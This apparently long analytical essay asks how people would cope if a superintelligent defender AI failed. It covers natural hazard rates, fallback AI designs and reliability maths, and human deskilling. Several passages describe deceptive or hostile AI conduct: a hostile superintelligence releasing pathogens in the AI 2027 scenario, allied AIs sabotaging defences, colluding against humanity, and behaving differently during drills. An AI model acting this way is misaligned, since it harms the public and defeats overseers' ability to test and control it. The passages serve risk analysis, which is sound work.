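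If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. To find the rate at which such a long survival would have been a one-in-ten piece of luck, set

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = ln(10) ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000.

At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving so long would have been e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors therefore conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If they start from a 315,000-year-old fossil found in Morocco, the limits become 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000.

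These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The first figure means that at any rate above 1 in 87,000, people would have had less than a one in ten chance of lasting this long, which is not the same as a one in ten chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000.

The chance of natural extinction during a one-year outage is at most about 0.001 per cent at the lower rate and 0.007 per cent at the higher. These limits rise to about 0.01 and 0.07 per cent for ten years, and to 0.1 and 0.7 per cent for a hundred. If engineers needed fifteen years to restore the defender, as in the earlier asteroid example, the chance would be at most 1 in 5,800 at the lower rate and 1 in 930 at the higher.

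### Are the survivors a fair sample?

Anyone who does this calculation will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the world has been, because nobody could do it if humanity had died out. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected on these grounds to earlier arguments that the Earth must be safe because it has lasted so long.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the bias with a toy model based on the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that humans survive it. If the catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 Earth-like planets and intelligent life survives on only 5 of those, 55 planets still have observers. Only 5 of these 55 planets have the catastrophe in their history, so observers would estimate the risk at about 9 per cent when it was 50 per cent.

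Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the bias exists and calculate how large it could be. They assume that the time a new species needs to develop science varies by chance. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years and science usually took a million, a few species would still develop science before dying out, but typically within about 1,000 years, so their histories would be short. A species with a 200,000-year history can therefore still rule out such a high extinction rate. In this model, the bias never changes the limits by more than a factor of two. At worst, 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000, and 1 in 14,000 becomes about 1 in 12,000.

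Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' answer assumes that science could have developed earlier than it did. If every species needed exactly 195,000 years to develop science, every species able to ask the question would have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of the human record would count as evidence. They find a fixed delay implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development evidently varied a good deal.

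Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on whether humans have been lucky. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. Both imply annual extinction risks well below the ceilings, so the argument seems sound for extinction.

### How often do lesser disasters happen?

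Humanity's survival record is much less reassuring about disasters that kill millions and leave billions alive. At the rate in the table below, about twelve super-eruptions should have happened in the past 200,000 years. If each had carried a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been 1 in 4,096, so the risk from each was very probably lower. But any of them might have killed half of the people then alive, and humanity would still have survived.

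Volcanologists grade eruptions by magnitude, and each step up means ten times as much erupted material. Tambora, which erupted in Indonesia in 1815, was a 7. The risk researcher Lara Mani, quoted by the University of Birmingham, puts the chance of another magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six, based on ice cores. That works out to about 1 in 550 a year. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) gives an estimate of about once in 17,000 years for super-eruptions, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material. An older estimate was once in 1.1 million years, so estimated rates for the rarest events can change greatly when geologists revisit them.

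The Center for Global Development estimates an even chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years, or about 2.7 per cent a year. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Will there be another pandemic in our lifetime* gives 2.5 to 3.3 per cent a year, and Airfinity, a health analytics company, gives 27.5 per cent in ten years, or about 3.2 per cent a year. The three estimates agree closely, but the first two come from the same team of modellers. Baum cites 1.6 per cent a year for a pandemic that kills at least one person in a thousand, which COVID-19 probably did.

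Baum also collects estimates of how often solar storms like the Carrington event, which disrupted telegraphs in 1859, occur. The estimates range from once in 100 years to once in 500 years. Asteroids at least a kilometre across have hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, but astronomers now know where most of them are. *Extinction of the human species* puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

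| Hazard | Yearly rate | 1-year outage | 10-year outage | 100-year outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | 1 in 63 to 1 in 30 | 1.6–3.3% | 15–28% | 80–96% |
| Carrington-class solar storm | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 0.2–1% | 2–10% | 18–63% |
| Magnitude 7 eruption | 1 in 550 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 17% |
| Super-eruption | 1 in 17,000 | 0.006% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Impact of an asteroid over 1 km | 1 in 12 million | 0.000008% | 0.00008% | 0.0008% |
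| Natural extinction from any cause (ceiling) | 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 14,000 | 0.001–0.007% | 0.01–0.07% | 0.1–0.7% |

Because the rates of independent hazards add up, the chance of at least one pandemic, solar storm or magnitude 7 eruption of these sizes during a fifteen-year outage is between about one in four and one in two. If outages lasted that long, a society that relied on a defender should expect to need its backup against nature fairly often. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* (2021) notes that regulators usually require precautions against events that are less extreme and no more frequent.

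### Asteroids

Of the hazards in the table, people are best prepared for the rarest, the impact of an asteroid more than a kilometre across. Surveys have tracked about 95 per cent of these asteroids and shown that the known ones will miss. This has cut the estimated chance of an impact in a century from 1 in 5,000, the long-run rate, to about 1 in 120,000. The catalogue of orbits would remain useful for decades after a defender stopped, provided that people had kept a copy they could read.

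Asteroid deflection has had one full test. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one, and cut the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. The collision changed its speed by roughly 2.7 millimetres per second. By the straight-line estimate from the earlier example, a push that size would need about 75 years to shift an asteroid's arrival point by one Earth radius. Engineers with only three years would need a much heavier spacecraft, several of them, or a nuclear explosive. Engineers have shown they can hit and move an asteroid of this size, but they have no deflection spacecraft ready to launch.

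Astronomers have found a smaller share of small asteroids than of large ones, and a comet from the outer solar system might give only months of warning. Even an impact that did no damage could be dangerous if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space set off some kind of military reaction.

### Solar storms

A severe solar storm begins when the Sun throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud reaches Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, which drives unwanted currents through long power lines and can overheat the transformers connected to them. In March 1989, one such storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

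Satellites can see the cloud leave the Sun, and even the fastest clouds take most of a day to arrive. Grid operators can use that time to cancel maintenance, reduce the load on vulnerable lines and prepare to switch some of them off. These are ordinary electrical engineering measures, as are storing spare transformers and fitting devices that block the currents.

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so replacing many at once could take years. Studies of a modern Carrington event disagree widely, with the worst estimates being trillions of dollars in damage and several years of recovery. Even stronger solar storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, and researchers know much less about what one of those would do to a modern grid.

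A solar storm could also cause the outage, which would break the formula's assumption that the hazard and the outage are unrelated. Suppose such storms come once in 150 years, one in five would stop the defender by cutting its power, and other faults stop it once in 1,000 years. Storms would then stop it once in 750 years, and more than half of all outages would begin with a damaged grid. The builders could avoid most of this by giving the defender its own protected power supply. If they didn't, people would have to run their hospitals and waterworks without electricity or the defender, and the engineers trying to restart it would need power too.

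### Eruptions and food without much sunlight

Nobody can stop a large eruption, but people can watch volcanoes for warning signs and evacuate. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the world's volcanoes are unmonitored. Most of the very largest eruptions also follow more than a century of quiet, so few communities have experienced one. *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani) finds no coordinated action or large-scale investment to prepare for them.

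Most of the global danger from an eruption comes from the sulphur it sends into the upper atmosphere. The sulphur forms tiny droplets that block sunlight, cool the surface and can disrupt the monsoon rains for several growing seasons. A large asteroid impact would darken the sky in a similar way. According to Jehn and colleagues, only imports from Russia averted famine in Europe after Tambora erupted in 1815. The world now has eight times as many people and over forty times as much trade as it did then, so it has more ways to send help but also many more people who depend on deliveries.

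Stored food can cover a short harvest failure. If harvests fall by a fraction *d* for *n* years, people need a reserve of *d* × *n* years' supply to keep eating normally. A fall of 10 per cent for three years requires a little under four months' supply. A fall of 50 per cent for five years requires two and a half years' supply, which is far more than any country is likely to store. Rationing and eating grain meant for animals would reduce the shortfall, but people would still need to produce food with less sunlight.

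Researchers use the term "resilient foods" for foods that people could produce in such conditions. The simplest are ordinary crops grown in new places, such as cold-tolerant varieties planted closer to the equator. Jehn and colleagues think that in the worst cases most countries would have no suitable varieties and would have to import seed. They consider seaweed a promising source of a significant share of the world's calories, especially around the Pacific. Fishing would probably provide less food than usual, as it did in many regions after Tambora. People in heavily forested countries could grow fungi on wood.

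Factories could also supply food. Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas, and manufacturers can grow them in tanks without sunlight and dry them into a protein powder. Engineers could convert paper mills to make sugar from wood fibre, and adapt breweries and biorefineries. American car makers switched to building aircraft in the Second World War, and many companies began making disinfectant during COVID-19, so fast conversion is possible. It works only between similar industries, though, and engineers would need finished designs before the emergency began. Nobody has yet made these foods on the scale a global harvest failure would require.

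These measures require governments that can ration food and keep trading, but not a superintelligence. When one exporter bans food exports to protect its own people, the countries that buy from it run short and may then impose bans of their own. Jehn and colleagues found no country resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia came closest because it is remote, grows a lot of food and has varied climates, but it would still depend on trade and cooperation.

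### Pandemics

Natural pandemics are the most frequent of these hazards. They are probably easier to stop than an engineered attack because nobody has designed the virus to defeat existing medicines. The respirators, clean air, sequencing and vaccines described in the previous section would help. *Extinction of the human species* finds no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

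The losses could still be terrible. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated hundreds of thousands of possible outbreaks and estimated that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Most years would have far fewer deaths, and a few would have many times more. At that average, the expected toll of a fifteen-year outage would be about 37 million deaths if the world were as prepared as it is today.

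Airfinity estimates from its own modelling that strong defences would cut the ten-year risk of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 from 27.5 per cent to about 8 per cent, according to Northeast Herald's *Strong pandemic defence system could reduce chance of another COVID like pandemic*. No outbreak has tested that claim, but *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022) points out that practically every country was unprepared in 2020, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Jehn and colleagues write that the more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively during COVID-19 and had fewer deaths, possibly because people trusted the rules and followed them.

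### Would the survival record still apply?

The low ceiling on natural extinction risk comes from the record of people who, like the societies in Karnofsky's evidence, could look after themselves. Even with this list of defences, it doesn't show that people could manage natural hazards without a defender. Baum objects to treating the risk as constant when the population has changed so much. He imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, facing a disaster that people can survive only by subsistence farming, so an eruption that their ancestors survived might kill them all.

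The same mathematics shows how little evidence there is about newer ways of living. If disasters occurred at a rate of ln(10)/*t* a year, the chance of *t* years without one would be one in ten, and this rate can serve as an upper limit. The human species has lasted 200,000 years, so its limit is 1 in 87,000 a year. The limit rises to 1 in 4,300 for civilisation, which is about 10,000 years old and which natural hazards have never ended everywhere, and to 1 in 61 for electric grids, which have existed for about 140 years. For a society that had lived under a defender for twenty years, it would be about one in nine, which rules out almost nothing. Even those twenty years would be poor evidence of the risk without the defender, because it would have been handling the hazards.

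Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined, and that modern conditions could make a natural hazard worse. Even so, anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern life has raised the risk at least fourteenfold. Air travel and crowded cities might explain part of that increase, and a population's inability to feed itself might explain more.

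Dependence on the defender can multiply the losses from a natural hazard without making the hazard more likely. The chance of a magnitude 7 eruption during a fifteen-year outage is 2.7 per cent, however dependent people are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the eruption would kill 1 per cent of eight billion people if they could ration food and move crops, and 20 per cent if only the defender knew how. The expected deaths would be about 2 million in the first case and 43 million in the second.

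A defender could also leave people exposed to new dangers. Baum discusses proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise fast. If the defender had been running the spraying, people would need to take over the aircraft almost at once, and a pandemic or solar storm in the same years might prevent them from doing so.

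People today might fare better because the population is larger and more widely spread than any before it, and has medicine and far more wealth. Baum accepts that these changes may have lowered some of the risks. A good defender might lower them further by filling granaries, protecting transformers and mapping every dangerous asteroid. Those protections would still exist when an outage began. But people would have to run the rest themselves, including the volcano observatories, the power grid and food rationing, and they might be badly out of practice.

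## Could less capable AI under human control take over the defence?

People who were badly out of practice could still get help from a fallback AI, a weaker, separate system they control, as long as it hadn't failed along with the defender. During an outage, it might calculate an asteroid's orbit, search sequencing data for a new virus, or work out how to share a poor harvest, and people would decide what to do with the results.

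Less capable AI under human control is useful as a fallback only if it survives whatever stopped the defender, deserves people's trust, and is strong enough for the threat. Meeting all three conditions is hard because the obvious way to make a fallback stronger is to build it more like the defender, which also makes it harder for people to understand and more likely to have the same faults.

### Which systems to keep

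The most cautious choice is a set of narrow tools. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that AI becomes uncontrollable when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is very capable but narrow, while a small language model is general but not very capable. Aguirre calls systems that avoid the full combination "Tool AI" and wants people to build them instead of a superintelligence. He doesn't propose them as a backup in case a superintelligence fails, but they could serve that purpose too.

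Some very useful AI tools are small. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, a general language model from 2023. Many countries could afford to train and keep tools of that size without borrowing anything from the defender.

A narrow tool can fail when its job turns out to be broader than it looked. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving seems like a narrow task. Running an epidemic response surely requires even broader knowledge. A health minister can't use a vaccine-design tool to find out that the roads to the clinics have flooded, so people or other software have to connect the tool to the rest of the response.

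*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a much larger system of this kind, called comprehensive AI services. Many AI systems each perform a task, such as translation, and people choose the goals. One service develops new services, so people facing an unfamiliar threat could ask for a tool that nobody had prepared. Drexler expects the whole collection to approach superintelligent ability eventually, so a fallback would have to be a smaller version. He also warns that these services could help people build dangerous AI agents, which pursue goals on their own. This would be a particular worry during an outage, when the defender could not stop them.

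Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. Such a system could have very broad knowledge without having goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain the answers were. In an outbreak, officials could ask how likely each of ten vaccines was to work and then test the best two.

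But people would have to carry out every step themselves, which could be too slow during a cyberattack. Somebody could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and feeding its answers to a program that takes those actions. Aguirre thinks it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that people can't easily convert this way.

The most flexible fallback would be a general model about a generation older than the most advanced one. It could write software, run laboratory equipment and coordinate deliveries, and people would know many of its faults from years of use. But a model one generation behind a superintelligence isn't necessarily safe. If the defender is as far above people as people are above apes, as in Goertzel's proposal, its predecessor might be far above people too. Builders would therefore need to choose a model based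 on whether people can supervise it rather than how it compares with the defender. Aguirre thinks tools about as powerful as the most advanced systems of early 2025 are "probably manageable", but he doesn't extend that judgement to stronger ones.

A sensible fallback would probably mix these designs. Narrow tools could do the jobs people can list beforehand, and an older general model could help connect them. Aguirre describes composite systems in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways people can monitor. People might not understand how every component worked, but no single component would come close to the dangerous combination.

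### Would it survive the failure?

A fallback doesn't help if the fault that stops the defender also stops the fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki count independent fallback capacity among the things that determine whether people can interrupt a dangerous AI process. They stress that the fallback has to be independent of the particular failure it is meant to handle.

Let *p* be the chance that the defender fails in a given year. Let *b* be the share of those failures that are common-cause failures, which disable the fallback as well. If the fallback survives, let *q* be the chance that it fails to do its job anyway. Then

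P(both fail) = *p* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*].

Inside the brackets, *b* covers the failures that hit both systems, and (1 − *b*) × *q* covers those in which the fallback survives but isn't good enough.

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.2. If one defender failure in twenty also disables the fallback, *b* is 0.05, and the chance that both fail in a given year is 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.0024, or about 1 in 420. If half of the defender's failures disable the fallback, the chance rises to 0.006, or 1 in 167. Builders might try to compensate by making the fallback ten times as reliable:

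| Share of defender failures that also disable the fallback | Both fail, if *q* is 20% | Both fail, if *q* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% a year | 0.02% a year |
| 5% | 0.24% a year | 0.07% a year |
| 50% | 0.60% a year | 0.51% a year |

The better fallback cuts the risk by about 70 per cent if it rarely fails together with the defender, but by only 15 per cent if the two fail together half the time. Beyond a certain point, builders would reduce the risk more by spending money on making the fallback different from the defender than on making it better.

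The same fault could get into both systems through shared training data. If both models learned from studies that wrongly described a family of viruses as harmless, both might ignore an outbreak of one of those viruses. Engineers also often train small models on the output of larger ones, a process called distillation. A fallback distilled from the defender would be cheap and capable, but it might inherit the defender's mistakes about what counts as a threat.

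Hardware is another shared weakness. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so the defender and its fallback would probably depend on the same suppliers. A hidden fault in one chip design could stop both. Even if the fallback kept working, its operators would need spare parts, and the defender might have been running the factories that made them.

People would also be tempted to let the defender design its own backup, since it would be a far better engineer than any of them. Suppose a human team can build a fallback with a *q* of 0.3 and a *b* of 0.05, while the defender can design one with a *q* of 0.05 and a *b* of 0.4, because its own errors carry over into the design. When the defender fails, the human team's version also fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 34 per cent of cases, and the defender's version fails in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 43 per cent.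 In ordinary tests while the defender was working, however, its design would have failed only a sixth as often as the human team's.

The value of *b* also depends on the kind of failure. A software fault in the defender would disable the fallback only by accident, but a hostile superintelligence would try to disable it. Suppose that three in ten failures are hostile, that *b* is 0.9 in those and 0.05 in the rest, and that *q* is 0.2 throughout. The chance of losing both systems is then about 0.0044 a year, and hostile failures account for more than 60 per cent of it. The real share would probably be higher, because a fallback that survived a hostile failure would also face a much harder job.

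Builders can lower *b* by using different suppliers, storing older chips, having a separate team write the software, and keeping copies that never connect to the defender's networks. Separate teams may still make the same mistake if part of the problem is hard for everyone. Operators also need to run the fallback regularly with the defender disconnected, or they may not discover until an emergency that it relies on the defender for data or passwords.

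All of this has to happen before a failure. Rost describes how several weaknesses in financial regulation together worsened the 2007–2008 crisis. Governments strengthened the system afterwards, but the inequalities of power that had made it fragile also limited their reforms. A society that depended on a defender might find it just as hard to separate its backup from the defender later.

### Could people trust it?

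People would have a better chance of checking a weak AI than of checking the defender. Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a system's reasoning. They may lack the tools to see it, which better engineering might fix, or the reasoning may be beyond human minds even with perfect access. A fallback AI might well have the first problem, but it needn't have the second if its builders kept it close to human ability.

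Aguirre wants guarantees about what an AI with any autonomy will do. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the figure. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that a person can always shut it down, but so far only for quite short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove much more. They might start with a small program that surrounds the AI and limits what it can reach, since they could check that program without understanding the AI inside it.

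Where proof is impossible, people can test a fallback with drills. A fallback that failed one time in five would get through fourteen independent drills without a failure only about 4 per cent of the time, so fourteen successes in a row would be good evidence that *q* is below 0.2. Showing that the fallback is safe would take far more drills. Its operators would need about 30,000 in which it never turned on them to establish, with similar confidence, that the chance of it doing so in an emergency is less than 1 in 10,000. Even those drills would be weak evidence if the AI could recognise a drill and behave differently.

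A fallback's own safety matters because it could cause a disaster while the defender was still working. With a *b* of 0.05, the fallback in the example lowers the yearly chance of people being left undefended from 0.01 to 0.0024, a difference of 0.0076. If keeping the fallback raised the yearly chance of an equally bad disaster by more than that, people would be safer without it.

Precautions against loss can also increase the danger of theft. Suppose a government stores copies of the fallback at fifty sites so that no single attack can destroy them all. If thieves have a 1 per cent chance of success at each site every year, the annual chance that they steal at least one copy is about 40 per cent. Aguirre warns that people can usually strip the safeguards from a model once they have a copy. Stolen narrow tools are less dangerous, but not always harmless. People would want an expert virology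 system in a pandemic, but Aguirre suggests stricter regulation for such a system even if it is narrow and does nothing without instructions.

### Could the second-strongest AI protect people?

How strong a fallback has to be depends on the threat. The gap in intelligence between the defender and its fallback matters when the fallback has to face another AI, but it doesn't make a virus harder to stop. Writers disagree about how large a gap people could tolerate.

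Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a slightly weaker AI might be enough for the defence. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published three months earlier. In its worse ending, a superintelligence with goals its makers never intended covers the prairies with factories. In 2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

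Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He estimated that better air might cut the spread of a disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by a factor of three, and modest improvements to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of eighteen. With a disease as contagious as measles, each case might otherwise lead to fifteen more. After these reductions it would lead to about 0.8, and the disease would die out.

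Buterin estimates that the measures together could reduce transmission perhaps ten- to twentyfold. A tenfold reduction would still leave each measles case causing 1.5 more, so most of the measures would need to work about as well as he hopes. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't predict a clean victory.

His argument holds only if local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run the world's physical security, the AI can't hack all of their defences at once, and it can't persuade everyone that defence is unnecessary. To counter persuasion, he proposes that people use their own AI to analyse what they see and hear. Each person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have an adviser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

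Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubted that anyone would have such an adviser. He expected the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out. He thought that even a six-month lead would probably be too large, because the stronger AI might sabotage the weaker one's work or think of a strategy it had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy AI. But he expected the extra work of making its AI trustworthy to put a careful company more than three months behind. He also pointed out that securing France's power grid against hackers would not save the country from an army of robots.

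The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay makes little difference, because installing equipment all over the world and carrying out an AI takeover both take years. Suppose an attacking AI takes three years to build what it needs, and a defending AI starts six months later and takes two years to install filters and sensors. The defences are ready with six months to spare. If the attacker needs only one year, the defences are eighteen months late, but they would have been a year late even without the delay. Davidson is right that six months decides the outcome only when the two jobs take nearly the same time. This doesn't resolve Kokotajlo's worry that the attacker may find a method the filters don't stop.

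Abram Demski, another AI researcher, objected that the best AIs in *AI 2027*, which would have to develop the defences, are all allied with one another. They could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plan, or produce a poor version. He thought having hundreds of AI companies instead of a few might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. In the formula, *b* could stay high however many separate systems people kept.

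To check for this kind of sabotage, Davidson suggested that a company ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. An excellent defence that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what such an omission meant. Lukas Finnveden thought pressure could have a substantial effect if it came from the whole company. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he expected the company's leaders to trust their AI. People who had lived safely under a defender for decades would probably trust it even more.

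Finnveden also worried that several superintelligences with bad goals might join forces against humanity and divide what they won. Rost suggests having several superintelligences check one another to avoid depending on a single system, and such collusion would weaken that remedy. Drexler thinks that collusion is fragile and that people can easily prevent it, at least among systems that only answer questions. Davidson asked why an AI would side with other AIs when it could report them to people for a reward, especially since people have laws and courts to back their promises. Finnveden favoured offering such deals but doubted that people would offer enough. He added that people probably couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth once the AIs passed some level of ability.

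*AI 2027* describes a race in which everyone is still building AI. A defender that turned on people would be years ahead and would already run the robots. Under Goertzel's design, there might be no second-strongest AI, because the Nanny would have prevented anyone from making one. Buterin himself warns that relying on one dominant AI removes the means to resist it if it goes wrong. His essay therefore gives people a reason to install filters and secure their computers while the defender is loyal, but little reason to think a fallback could beat it later.

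Less capable AI under human control would be better placed to take over if the defender failed without turning hostile. If the defender had kept everyone else from building advanced AI, this fallback might be the most capable system still running. Any rival would have to catch up with it, which might give people time to find and contain the rival first.

### Keeping a stronger AI out

Computer security may offer a weaker AI its best chance against a stronger one, because developers can examine a program before an attacker sees it. Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run if good tools for finding flaws are widely available, since developers will use them before releasing their software. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts. He expects ordinary software to keep having bugs, because companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. But he thinks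 people could hold the systems that keep them alive to a much higher standard.

A fallback AI only slightly less capable than the attacker could fail to protect a large program. Suppose the program has 100 serious flaws and the fallback finds 95. An attacker with an even chance of finding each of the other five has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If engineers instead strip the program down until it has only two flaws, and the fallback has a 95 per cent chance of finding each, it has a 90 per cent chance of finding both and leaving none for the attacker. A weak fallback should therefore protect small, simple systems, such as the controller of a water pump, and people should keep complicated software away from those systems.

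Mathematical proof could help even more. Aguirre proposes a national effort to rewrite software so that engineers can verify its security. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a short program can check one step by step. The defender could write the proofs before it failed, and people could check them without understanding how it found them.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay, argued that a hostile superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what a proof actually showed. A proof about software also offers no protection if the chip doesn't run the software as the proof assumes. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to design critical hardware so that people can verify it too.

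### Why a few months' lag today tells us little

Rival AI companies have often been close in capability. A participant in the same discussion noted that three of them released leading models within three months of each other in 2025. Rost also cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models. This evidence might suggest that a fallback a few months behind the defender could keep up with it.

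But the same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in ability. In July 2025 Buterin put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete alone at about seven months. At that rate, a system six months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long. If AI systems sped up their own development until the doubling time was one month, a system six months ahead could handle tasks 64 times as long. Task length is only a rough measure of ability, and a superintelligence might also use science that the fallback didn't know.

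A fallback AI might stay the same for years while competing companies keep improving their models. If people keep one version through twenty quiet years because they have tested it thoroughly, it will be twenty years out of date when they need it. It may still calculate orbits and design vaccines well, and that would be enough in many outages. If they replace it every few years, they will have to repeat the drills each time and check that the new version doesn't depend on the defender. They will also need people who know how to use it without the defender's help.

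## How fast does unused human ability fade, and how long does it take to restore?

While the defender did its job, there would be little real work for the operators of a fallback AI or for the virologists, grid engineers and astronomers who might have to take over. Some of their skills would fade, and some of the defender's work might always have been beyond human ability.

*Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, from supersession, in which AI comes to do things that no human was ever able to do. The paper proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve to maintain the technical skills a society needs to keep power over its critical systems. It leaves open which threats the reserve should cover, how to measure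 the skills and what policies would sustain them.

An astronomer who can compute an orbit can keep the skill by computing one every month. But if the defender can design a working vaccine for a new virus without trials, virologists can't maintain that ability through practice, because none of them has ever had it. People could store the defender's finished vaccines or go back to the slower human method of testing many candidates, which they would have to keep practising.

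Some skills fall between these cases. The defender might invent a kind of power station that human engineers could learn to run but never had. In *The generative paradox*, a paper about education, Trifonov and Levit (2026) distinguish losing an ability from never having learned it. After a few decades under a defender, most missing abilities would probably be ones that people had never learned. If careers last forty years, experts' ages are evenly spread and nobody trains successors, half the experts will have retired after twenty years and all after forty, even if none forgets anything.

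### What happened to doctors and pilots

The closest evidence on deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

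The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided colonoscopies before they had used the AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterwards. All of them were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. The researchers adjusted for the differences they measured, but others may remain. They did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or a longer trend could explain some of the fall. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

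A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which is a different measure from the Polish one. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before using the AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but this rise almost vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

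The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, but the Polish estimate lies just outside it.

In Japan, 53 doctors did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided colonoscopies, and the others did not change significantly. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the AI as with it. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, which would be an effect of using the AI rather than a loss of skill.

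So it is unclear whether a few months of AI assistance makes doctors worse. These doctors also all kept performing colonoscopies, whereas people who rely on a superintelligent defender might not do their old jobs for decades. Aviation has a longer record of automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which found that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. An older review of many kinds of skill similarly found that skill at cognitive and accuracy-based tasks fades faster than skill at physical ones.

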